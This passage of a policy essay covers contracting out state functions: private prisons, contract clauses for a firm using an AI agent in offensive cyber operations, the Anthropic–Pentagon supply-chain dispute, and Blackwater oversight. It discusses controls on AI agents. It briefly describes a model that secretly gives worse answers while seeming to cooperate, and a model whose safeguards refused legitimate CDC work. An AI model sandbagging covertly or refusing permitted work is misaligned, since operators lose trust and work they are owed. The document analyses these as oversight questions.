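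A public employee behaves differently because the government owns the facility and has to approve any change. The two bargain over what a cut is worth after subtracting the harm, so the employee takes the harm into account. But she gets at most half of the gain, and less if the government could carry out her idea with somebody else, so she makes too little effort. In the theory, her effort satisfies (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard she is to replace. The table uses λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 the net value falls to about 0.11.

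Her incentive to improve quality is weak for the same reason. A contractor that invents a better way to protect bystanders also has to persuade the government to pay for it, but it can expect half of the gain, which is at least as much as she gets. The theory therefore predicts that contractors will always be cheaper but may provide better or worse quality.

Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should keep the police and armed forces public but buy weapons from private firms, because a contract can set performance tests for a weapon. An agency could split the server operation the same way, by buying the exploit and having its own staff use it. The agency can test an exploit on a copy of the gang's software before paying for it, but it has no comparable test for how carefully a contractor will use it.

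The theory probably understates the difficulty for secret operations. It assumes that the government can see a loss of quality but cannot prove it in court, whereas an agency may never learn that a website abroad went down. It also assumes that the harm from a cut never exceeds the savings, but skipping a two-day check could easily cause greater harm if one of the websites belongs to a hospital. However, the theory leaves out competition between contractors, which would help if the agency could tell which ones were careful. It also assumes that officials serve the public. Hart and colleagues add that bribery leads to too much contracting and political patronage to too little.

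### Evidence from private prisons

Prison contracts can be very detailed. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons when Hart and colleagues wrote, yet its rule on force was essentially a list of permitted purposes and the phrase "only as a last resort". In one Tennessee comparison, a private prison recorded 214 injuries over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two public prisons, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

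A worse case was a detention centre in New Jersey that the company ESMOR ran for the immigration service. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but ESMOR found that people who had guarded warehouse goods would qualify. It broke the terms on training. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had also failed to enforce the terms it did have.

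A later study with more data, by the Justice Department's internal watchdog (DOJ OIG 2016), compared 14 private federal prisons with similar public ones over four years. The private prisons had more safety and security incidents per inmate in most key areas. Reason Foundation's *Examining the Inspector General's Report on Private Prisons* points out that the review was about monitoring and did not consider whether to stop using the companies. The review also cannot show that cost-cutting caused the incidents.

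Mukherjee's *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of the contract. Mississippi filled its private prisons in sudden steps, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. The state paid for each occupied bed per day, and inmates in private prisons served 90 extra days, which cancelled half of the savings. An earlier version, *Does Prison Privatization Distort Justice?*, found that these inmates received twice as many conduct violations, which can delay release, with no sign that they reoffended less. The figures do not prove that the companies kept people in for the money, because a more disorderly prison would also record more violations. But they do show that a state can lose much of its saving when it lets the contractor decide when to issue violations.

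### Scope, model and staff

If the security firm accesses its AI model through the developer's servers, the developer can change the model during the job, and the agency's contract with the firm does not bind the developer. This weakens almost every clause the agency might write.

To stop the firm from enlarging the job, a scope clause should list the machine, the permitted actions and the hours. A clause that only states a purpose, such as stopping the gang's attacks, leaves the firm to decide what serves it. A model update can still widen the job even if the contract stays the same. Given the same instruction, the old version might delete one program while the new one uses a saved password to enter a second machine, so the firm needs to enforce the list with controls outside the model. The agency should also reserve the right to narrow the task at no charge. Otherwise it has to buy the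 firm's consent whenever policy changes, which is one reason Hart and colleagues oppose contracting out diplomacy.

**Permitted models and versions** need their own clause, because the firm could otherwise switch to a cheaper model, much as ESMOR hired cheaper guards. Naming the version is not enough, because the developer may retire it, or keep the name and change the filters, standing instructions or tools around it. The clause should cover those settings too, and if any of them changes, permission should be suspended until the firm has repeated an agreed set of tests.

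The test set has to be large. If an agent stays within its limits in all of 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 clean trials, and even those provide little evidence about targets unlike the ones in the tests. Freezing the version may also leave the firm with a flaw that the developer has already repaired. The agency could accept an urgent repair at once but pause new operations until the tests are finished.

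Staff vetting keeps out people who might sell access or who do not know the work. The White House memorandum requires competence, but ESMOR's warehouse guards show the risk of defining it by job history, so the contract should require operators to pass a practical exercise. Operators should requalify before using an updated version of the agent, because someone who learned when to interrupt the old version may step in too late with the new one. Vetting the firm's staff does not cover the developer's engineers, who can change how the agent behaves without appearing on the firm's list.

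### Records, approval and information

Logs and audit rights reduce the problem that Hart and colleagues describe, because they let the agency prove some losses that would otherwise go unrecorded. Audit rights should include talking with the contractor's staff. ESMOR told its guards not to share information with immigration officials who worked in the same building. The Nashville prison contract, by contrast, required three government employees to be on the premises permanently, including one who monitored performance.

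A log shows which commands an AI agent ran, but investigators may need to run the same version again to find out why it ran them. They can't do that if the developer has replaced it. The firm should therefore buy a promise from the developer to keep that version and the developer's own server records for as long as anyone could bring a claim.

A human-approval clause keeps the choice of targets with officials. The memorandum requires written approval, but Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) finds it unclear who carries out an operation once it is approved. One passage refers to operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that officials would carry them out and companies would only support them. The contract must specify who commands the agent and who can stop it.

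An update can subtly weaken approval. If the old version required approval for each deletion and the new one groups ten deletions into one request, the official has to accept or refuse all ten. The contract should define which actions need approval, and software outside the model should block them until an official approves them. Each approval should also record the version it was given for.

The contract needs its own clause to prevent the firm from passing work to subcontractors the agency has not vetted, because the presidential memorandum on transnational cyber-enabled crime may not cover them. Its duty to disclose "all contractual relationships" appears to cover only agreements under which companies receive information about threats from businesses and public agencies, although Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) suggests that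 it may reach subcontracts.

The most important subcontractor is the AI developer, even if the firm buys access on standard terms. The firm should obtain promises from the developer about versions, records and notice of changes. A small firm has little bargaining power with a company like OpenAI, so the agency may have to negotiate one agreement with the developer for all its contractors.

Requiring firms to report incidents prevents them from quietly correcting a mistake and carrying on. Under the memorandum, companies must report operations that exceed their limits and any imminent attack on critical American infrastructure that they discover. These duties don't cover a known defect that hasn't yet affected the firm's operation. If the developer learns from another customer that its latest update sometimes ignores network limits, the firm has nothing to report and the developer owes the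 agency no warning. The contract should require the firm to get such warnings from the developer and pass them to the agency within an hour.

The agency also has to control what happens to **data**. Without limits, the firm could use the gang's stolen files to win new clients, or use a client's logs in ways the client never accepted. The law firm Steptoe advises companies that supply threat information to check whether they may disclose regulated data and customers' records for this use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks what protects a company that stays out of the programme when a participant uses its information. Everything the agent reads also passes through the model developer's servers. If the developer trained its next version on those files, deleting the originals would not reliably remove what the model had learned. The firm therefore needs a training ban and a storage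 limit on the developer in place before the operation begins.

### Indemnity, insurance and stopping the work

Companies will want an indemnity, a promise from the government to cover their losses, because the programme rests on executive action alone and gives them no new legal protections, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations*. Crowell & Moring specifically notes that the programme doesn't shield them from civil claims for collateral damage. A firm that follows an official's plan exactly has a good case for protection.

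The indemnity should cover what the official approved and exclude departures from it. If it covered everything, the firm would again keep the savings from carelessness while somebody else paid for the harm. Approved conduct and departures are hard to tell apart when the firm followed the plan but the model, after an update, did not. The firm will blame the developer, whose standard terms may exclude such losses. Between the agency and the firm, the contract could make the firm responsible if it used a version that had not passed the tests, and the agency responsible if the version had passed and the firm had obeyed every other term.

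Insurance can compensate people when the firm that harmed them has no money. An insurer also has its own reasons to inspect the firm. But it bases its price on the system it examined, and a later update may give it grounds to refuse a claim. An update can also cause losses at many firms at once. If 20 contractors use the same model and each has $10 million of cover from the same insurer, one bad update could produce $200 million of claims overnight. The agency should ask how much of the insurer's business depends on one developer, and the policy should cover updates that the firm did not choose.

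Suspending work is the quickest way for the agency to protect itself, and a badly written contract delays it. Hart and colleagues observe that a government can dismiss a general whom it suspects of treason, but must wait for a clear breach before it acts against a private army. The contract should therefore let an official suspend work on reasonable suspicion. The agency should pay the firm's basic costs during the suspension so that the firm has less reason to resist. The firm also needs a right to refuse an approved operation that it thinks will hurt someone. Wiley advises companies to find out the consequences of refusing, and the contract should impose none if the firm gives honest reasons in writing.

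The agent may still have access after termination ends the firm's authority, because the firm may still hold passwords and its tools may still be running on the gang's server. The contract should set out who removes them and who receives the logs. The developer can disrupt the removal by retiring the model or closing the account in the middle of an operation, so the firm needs a way to withdraw safely without the model, with ordinary software that its staff have practised using.

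### What a bond deters

A firm that posts a bond loses the money if it is caught breaking the contract. If the bond is B and the chance of detection is p, a breach costs the firm pB on average, so the bond deters a firm that cares only about average profit from any breach worth less than that. The memorandum lets the departments require a bond of at least $1 million. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, a $1 million bond deters breaches worth up to $200,000. Deterring a breach worth $1 million at the same chance of detection would take a $5 million bond.

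Suppose one unit in the worked case is worth $100,000. The contractor makes $400,000 by ignoring bystanders and $175,000 by choosing the level of effort that is best for everyone. Ignoring bystanders therefore earns it an extra $225,000, slightly more than the bond can deter, and does $450,000 more harm. The bond also applies to the extra cuts only if the contract forbids them. Otherwise the contractor has not broken the contract and forfeits nothing.

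Taking the whole bond for every breach also discourages firms from reporting their own breaches. A firm that reports a breach loses $1 million for certain, while one that hides it loses $200,000 on average. The contract could instead take slightly less than $200,000 from a firm that reports promptly and the full $1 million from one that conceals. A breach would still cost a firm about $200,000 on average, but the agency would be much more likely to learn of it.

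None of this money reaches an injured bystander unless the contract provides for it. The memorandum does not mention victims or specify who receives a forfeited bond. The bonds of 1812, by contrast, secured payment for damage that privateers did by breaking their orders. The contract should give injured people, including foreigners, the first claim on the money. Even then, the bond may be too small. If forty website owners lost $50,000 each, a $1 million bond would cover half of their $2 million in losses.

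### Three ways to pay

The payment terms affect how the firm behaves on every job, even when it breaks no clause. Suppose a careful operation takes 40 staff hours, a hasty one takes 10, and a deliberately slow one takes 80. Each hour costs the firm $150. The agency could pay $10,000 per operation, $200 per hour, or $20,000 if the server stays offline for a month. Careful and slow work each have a 50 per cent chance of keeping it offline that long. Hasty work has a 70 per cent chance, because the firm wipes the whole machine, including the forty websites on it.

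| Average profit for the firm | Careful | Hasty | Spun out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per operation | $4,000 | $8,500 | −$2,000 |
| Per hour | $2,000 | $500 | $4,000 |
| By result | $4,000 | $12,500 | −$2,000 |

Payment per operation creates the situation that Hart and colleagues analyse, because the firm keeps whatever it saves. Withholding part of the fee until someone has reviewed the logs would help, but if reviewers recognise hasty work half the time, the agency must withhold more than $9,000 of the $10,000 fee to outweigh the $4,500 the firm gains by hurrying.

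Payment by result is the most dangerous option here, although it looks the most businesslike. It rewards the firm only for the outcome the agency measures, and the quickest way to achieve that outcome harms the other customers' websites. Payment by result would suit work that harms nobody even when done too eagerly, such as finding flaws in a copy of the gang's software.

Hourly payment removes the reward for haste but can reward delay, as Mississippi's daily payments may have done. A cap on paid hours corrects this. With a cap of 40 hours, a firm that works carefully still earns $2,000, while one that stretches the work to 80 hours loses $4,000. The agency has to know roughly how long careful work takes and check that people did it. Checking is harder when the firm uses an AI agent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run in AISI's hardened range cost about $11 an hour. A firm that billed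 the run's 15.4 hours at the staff rate would collect $3,080 for work that no analyst had watched. The contract should therefore pay for machine time at cost and keep the hourly rate for named people whose decisions appear in the log.

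## Settling who may limit the military use of a model

An agency usually sets the limits on what its contractors may do, but a company that supplies the military with a general-purpose AI model may want to limit how the military uses it. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in dispute over such limits since late 2025, and two federal courts have reached different results under different statutes.

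### From the January memorandum to the designation

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

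That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

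Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

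The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal determinations followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him the two sides were "very close".

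### What each court decided

Hegseth had used two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system | Sabotage, extract data from or otherwise manipulate a product |
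| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Interim ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Stay refused, 8 April |
| Judgment | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin's March injunction restored the situation that existed before 27 February, but it did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit then declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

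In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused § 3252. By then the government had dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or change or shut down a deployed model, and that the department had to test and approve any new version before it went into use. Michael's memorandum also said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

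In early September Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was correct, because Lin's judgment had not affected the designation under § 4713.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation three weeks later. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to behave in certain ways, and its good intentions are irrelevant. In answer to the point about deployed models, the majority said the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and so depends on how Anthropic trains its next model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses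 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found that the failure to give Anthropic advance notice had done no harm, since the company had later put its case to Hegseth and lost. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive acts, because the words around "manipulate" in the statute include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be officially labelled a security threat.

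The majority is right that a maker's good intentions don't help a commander whose software stops working. But the majority's definition covers almost any design decision. It would include programming a drone to stay away from airports, because that controls how the drone functions and the military might one day want to fly there. Henderson's reading is more persuasive because it would still let the department reject a restricted product through ordinary purchasing.

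The evidence about motive is more evenly balanced. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view, though the press had been covering the dispute for weeks. Michael's memorandum, in which he complained about publicity, supports Lin's. Each court may have explained part of what happened. Anthropic's refusal is enough reason for the department to stop using Claude, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers, such as a company that makes army boots, from using Claude for their own accounting.

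### The position now

The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the § 3252 designation and related action by other agencies, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

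On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

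### OpenAI, the eight companies and the NSA

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Lin's order describes the agreement's terms only through an internal memorandum by Amodei, which a news site published. In it, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". The memorandum is weak evidence of what the contract contains, because it is a competitor's angry message to his staff. But if the safety layer is a technical filter, it can block a request while an operation is under way, whereas Anthropic had only a written promise from the department, which it could neither monitor nor enforce. OpenAI would then have more practical power over military operations than Anthropic ever had, provided that OpenAI controls the filter. If the department can switch it off, the filter limits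 the department only when backed by some further promise.

Under Hegseth's January memorandum, each of the Pentagon's May agreements with eight companies for classified systems should contain the "any lawful use" term unless he allowed an exception. The agreements show that the Pentagon had other suppliers, which makes it harder to describe one company's refusal as a veto. The eight companies had seen what happened to Anthropic two months earlier, so they may have signed without thinking the term wise.

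The government also kept using Anthropic's models. After the negotiations collapsed, the Pentagon used them to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). News reports in Lin's court record say that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos by about April. The press has also reported that the NSA uses Mythos for offensive work, but Lin made no finding about this. Such work would not necessarily cross either of Anthropic's two lines, because the company's military policy already allowed offensive cyber operations, but it would make it harder for the department to argue that it cannot trust Anthropic's models in sensitive operations. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities, which explains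 only defensive use.

### The argument for the state

An elected government answers to voters, legislators and courts for how it uses force, while a company's directors answer to its shareholders. A supplier whose terms forbid a lawful military operation removes an option that the public's representatives left open, and the public cannot vote the supplier's directors out. Limits on lawful force should therefore come from the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a "mission-critical" supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

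Michael also points out that the department buys much of its equipment from weapons manufacturers, and that if a manufacturer builds Claude into its products, Anthropic's restrictions may also apply to them. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those terms go well beyond the two prohibitions in the court record, so he may have been describing restrictions that Anthropic had already agreed to drop. But the general concern is reasonable, because a commander may not know which supplier's terms apply to a component inside a weapon.

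The argument depends on someone independent deciding what is lawful. In practice the department's own lawyers usually decide first, often in secret, and the people affected may never learn that there was anything to challenge. An "any lawful use" term then comes close to allowing any use the department believes is lawful. The democratic argument is much stronger for a use that Congress has debated and approved than for one it has never considered.

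### The argument for the supplier

Anthropic's simplest argument is that nobody has to sell a product for every purpose. A chemist may refuse to make poison for executions even where the death penalty is lawful. That argument justifies declining a contract but not, by itself, keeping control of a product after selling it.

Amodei argues that surveillance law lags behind what AI can do. An agency might lawfully obtain millions of people's location records, purchases and public posts. When analysts had to read them, the labour required protected most people from scrutiny. A model that can turn the same records into a profile of every person removes that protection without any change in the law. The gap is real, and a supplier may well notice it before Congress does. But a supplier has no better claim than anyone else to decide how to fill it, so its refusal to allow such use is easiest to defend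 as a temporary measure until legislators address the gap.

The case against autonomous weapons relied on knowledge of the product. Anthropic trains Claude and sees failures that a customer may miss, but the department also tests the models and knows far more about combat. Anthropic's knowledge gives the department a strong reason to listen to its warnings, and gives Anthropic a reason not to supply a model for a task at which it expects the model to fail. That knowledge does not support a permanent ban, because a later model might be reliable enough. An objection to even a reliable autonomous weapon is a moral one, and the engineers who built the model have no special authority on moral questions.

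### Four cases

A supplier's position is strongest when it refuses before signing a contract, because the department can buy from somebody else. The department can also protect itself against restrictions hidden in other companies' products by requiring each contractor to show that no supplier's terms interfere with the job. Lin noted that the department could have removed Claude through normal purchasing. The case is harder if there is no adequate substitute, because a refusal then deprives the state of the capability, and the government may consider compulsory production.

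The democratic objection is weak against a limit that the government has accepted in a contract. Officials of an elected government agreed to Anthropic's two prohibitions, and they could let the contract expire if they changed their minds. The main difficulty is deciding what the limit covers. Suppose drones attack a base faster than its crew can respond, and a commander wants a model to choose which drones to shoot down. It is unclear whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare if the drones carry no people.

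Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the offer was a mistake, even if Anthropic meant it to be helpful. A commander can plan around a fixed rule, but an exception that depends on a phone call gives the company a part in the decision to fire. The contract should define the difficult cases beforehand and let the military's own lawyers apply those definitions during an operation.

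When a supplier tries to limit the use of a model during an operation, the state has much the stronger case. The supplier sees only part of what is happening, and soldiers may die if their software stops. The department should therefore run a fixed copy of the model on systems that the supplier cannot reach, as the evidence showed it did with Claude Gov. Using a model through the developer's servers would not give the department this protection.

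A supplier that learns of a serious crime must still be able to report it to an inspector general or to Congress and refuse to supply the next version, without disabling the current one. It should also be free to ask questions. The Pentagon held it against Anthropic that one of the company's executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the Northern District of California court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. If the department treats questions as threats, suppliers will stop asking them, and officials may lose an early warning about misuse or malfunction.

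**Refusals by the model itself.** In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody at Anthropic had chosen to obstruct the agency's work; the model's general safeguards did not suit it. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice or negligence. The D.C. Circuit still treated a model's refusal to answer researchers as evidence of risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

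The court had reason to be concerned, because a model that refuses in combat could lead to deaths just as a supplier's decision could, but this risk applies to every developer's models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than anyone else's. A company that accepts "any lawful use" can still deliver a model that refuses a lawful order, because accepting those terms does not change how the model was trained.

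The department should require suppliers to disclose what they have trained a model to refuse, and should test the model on realistic tasks. It should also require refusals to be obvious to the operator. A crew can switch to another system if a model openly declines a task, but if the model appears to cooperate while giving worse answers, the crew may trust it until something goes wrong. A supplier that deliberately trained a model to do this would be committing hidden sabotage of the kind both statutes cover.

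### Ways to settle the question

**A statute** is the best way to set limits that protect the public, because it binds every supplier and the government alike. Congress could require a court's approval before an agency uses AI to build profiles of Americans from bulk data, and could specify which decisions to kill require a human. It could also define "manipulate" in § 4713 to cover only hidden or hostile acts. But Congress is slow. The House passed its annual defence policy bill by four votes in July, and the Senate has not voted on its own version, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. One analyst does not expect a final bill until early 2027. A law about particular weapons may also be out of date before it takes effect.

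Publishing the contract terms would help sooner. The Pentagon could publish the clauses on permitted uses in all eight classified agreements without revealing any operation. Voters could then see whether officials had given OpenAI something they had refused Anthropic, and other companies would know what they could ask for. A published term is still only a promise between two parties. They can change it at the next renewal, and it does not give people under surveillance a right to complain.

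**Joint review** suits disputes about reliability. Before the military used a model for a new kind of task, such as selecting targets, the supplier's engineers would present the model's known failures to military testers and an independent expert. They would publish as much of their findings as secrecy allowed. This would draw on what the supplier knows without letting it approve operations. If the two sides still disagreed, the department could go ahead with the models it already had, but the supplier would not have to provide a new one for that purpose. The review would be much less useful for surveillance, because that dispute is mainly about what the government ought to do, which more testing would not settle.

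**A right to refuse without punishment** would protect suppliers that cannot accept the government's terms. The government could still end the contract, buy elsewhere and keep the product out of its own systems, but it could not call the company a security threat for disagreeing openly or interfere with its unrelated customers. In return, the supplier would state its limits before signing and keep the service running for an agreed period while the government moved to another system. Anthropic offered such a transition, so the arrangement would have placed little burden on the Pentagon in February.

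This right lets the company refuse work it objects to and protects its business, but does little for anyone else. If one developer refuses a government request for mass surveillance, another of the eight may agree, and the people under surveillance will be no better protected. Therefore, only a law that applies to whichever company takes the work can address Amodei's concerns about surveillance.

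## Supervising contractors: private military companies and AI testing firms

Limits on what a contractor may do work only if somebody can tell when the contractor breaks them. American agencies struggled with this in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they hired companies much faster than they hired people to supervise them. AI developers had a similar problem in 2026, when models that an outside firm was testing broke into real organisations and nobody noticed for months.

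### The contracting record in Iraq and Afghanistan

In March 2011 the US Defense Department had about 155,000 contractor staff in Iraq and Afghanistan and about 145,000 troops, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the contractors cooked, drove, built or translated, but some 28,000 worked in private security.

Congress had set up a Commission on Wartime Contracting to examine the spending. In *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), it estimated that waste and fraud had consumed $31 billion to $60 billion of about $206 billion in contracts and grants. The Commission assumed that 10 to 20 per cent went on waste and another 5 to 9 per cent on fraud, so the range is an informed judgement, not a sum of documented losses.

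The US government had too few officials to check contractors' work. An Army panel chaired by Jacques Gansler, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, reported in 2007 that the Army's contracting workload had grown sevenfold and that staffing had not kept pace. Only about half the contracting staff held the certification their jobs required. The State Department had a contract worth about $2.5 billion with the company DynCorp to train Iraqi police. Government auditors found that at times a single official in Iraq was responsible for checking DynCorp's work.

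Officials knew even less about subcontractors. *Warlord, Inc.* (2010), by the staff of a House subcommittee, examined a $2.16 billion contract to truck supplies across Afghanistan. The trucking firms paid local armed groups to protect their convoys, and some of the money may have reached the Taliban. With one limited exception, no military manager had watched the trucks on the road or met the main security providers. Officials could count deliveries, but they could not learn from the count which armed groups the contract was funding.

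### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American security company, opened fire on civilians in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad. The State Department had hired Blackwater and two competitors to protect its diplomats. The embassy's regional security office assigned the missions and was supposed to supervise them, but no official was with the guards that day.

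A car bomb had exploded near a compound where other Blackwater guards were protecting an American official. A support team called Raven 23, made up of 19 men in four armoured vehicles, drove out to help secure the route back. Prosecutors later said its leader had disregarded an order by taking the team to the square. The guards stopped the traffic and within minutes began shooting at a white Kia. They killed the driver, who was a medical student, and his mother, who was a doctor. They then fired machine guns and grenades at other cars and at people trying to get away. The Iraqi government counted 17 dead, and American prosecutors eventually brought charges over 14 deaths.

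A Blackwater contractor working at the embassy wrote the first official report, according to CNN, and it said that eight to ten people had attacked the convoy. American soldiers who reached the square soon after the shooting found no evidence of enemy fire, and Iraqi investigators called the killings unprovoked. FBI agents did not start work in Baghdad until about two weeks later. They found that at least 14 of the 17 killings broke the rules on deadly force, the New York Times reported. The guards' lawyers said their clients had believed that the Kia was a bomb and that insurgents were shooting at them.

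State Department investigators had taken statements from the guards and promised not to use them in a prosecution. Because prosecutors had relied on evidence that came from those statements, a judge dismissed the case in 2009. An appeals court revived it, and in 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three colleagues of manslaughter. An appeals court overturned Slatten's conviction, and his second trial ended without a verdict. A third jury convicted him again, and he received a life sentence. The other three had their 30-year sentences cut to between 12 and 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

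The State Department had plenty of warning about Blackwater. Staff of the House oversight committee counted 195 shooting incidents involving the company between January 2005 and September 2007, and its guards fired first in more than 80 per cent of them. In August 2007 a State Department investigator, Jean Richter, went to Baghdad to examine the contract. He reported that Blackwater's local manager had threatened to kill him, and that embassy officials had then sided with the company and told him to leave. In a memorandum finished about two weeks before the shooting, he wrote that the officials meant to manage the contractors had become subservient to them.

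### What changed, and whether it helped

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ordered department agents to accompany Blackwater's convoys. She also ordered cameras in the vehicles and the recording of radio traffic. In December 2007 the State and Defense Departments agreed common rules for using force and investigating incidents. Congress then required regulations covering the training, weapons and incident reports of all private guards in combat zones.

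The Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that supervision in Iraq had improved, and the department's guards there had no further incident on the scale of Nisour Square. But violence in Iraq was falling sharply at the same time, so the guards had fewer occasions to shoot. Auditors also found gaps in the incident records, which makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable. Having an official in the convoy probably did help, because she could contradict a false report the same day.

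The department still struggled to act on what it knew. In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published evidence of abusive hazing and understaffing among the private guards at the American embassy in Kabul. Officials had warned the contractor, ArmorGroup, in writing many times since 2007 but renewed its contract anyway. Replacing hundreds of guards in a war zone would have been difficult, and ArmorGroup's managers presumably knew that.

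### The Montreux Document and the code of conduct

Governments also tried to agree on who should supervise such companies. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the talks, and 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China and Iraq, finished the Montreux Document in September 2008. It restates existing law on private military and security companies in armed conflict and adds about 70 recommended practices. About 60 states now support the document, which creates no new legal obligations and no enforcement body.

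The document sorts duties according to a state's connection with the company:

- A contracting state hires the company. It keeps its own obligations under the law of war, and it may not hand over tasks that the law reserves for officials, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. It should check the company's record before hiring and monitor its work afterwards.
- A territorial state is where the company operates. It should license companies and check that they comply with the licence.
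- A home state is where the company is registered or has its headquarters. It should consider requiring permission to export such services, and it should monitor the companies it permits.

All three states must do what they can to prevent and punish serious violations. Iraq used its position as the territorial state when it refused Blackwater a licence in 2009. In the security firm example, the country hosting the criminal gang's server could not do the same, because the United States would not tell it about the operation. For a secret cyber operation, the United States would be both the contracting state and the home state, so no second government would notice if its supervision failed.

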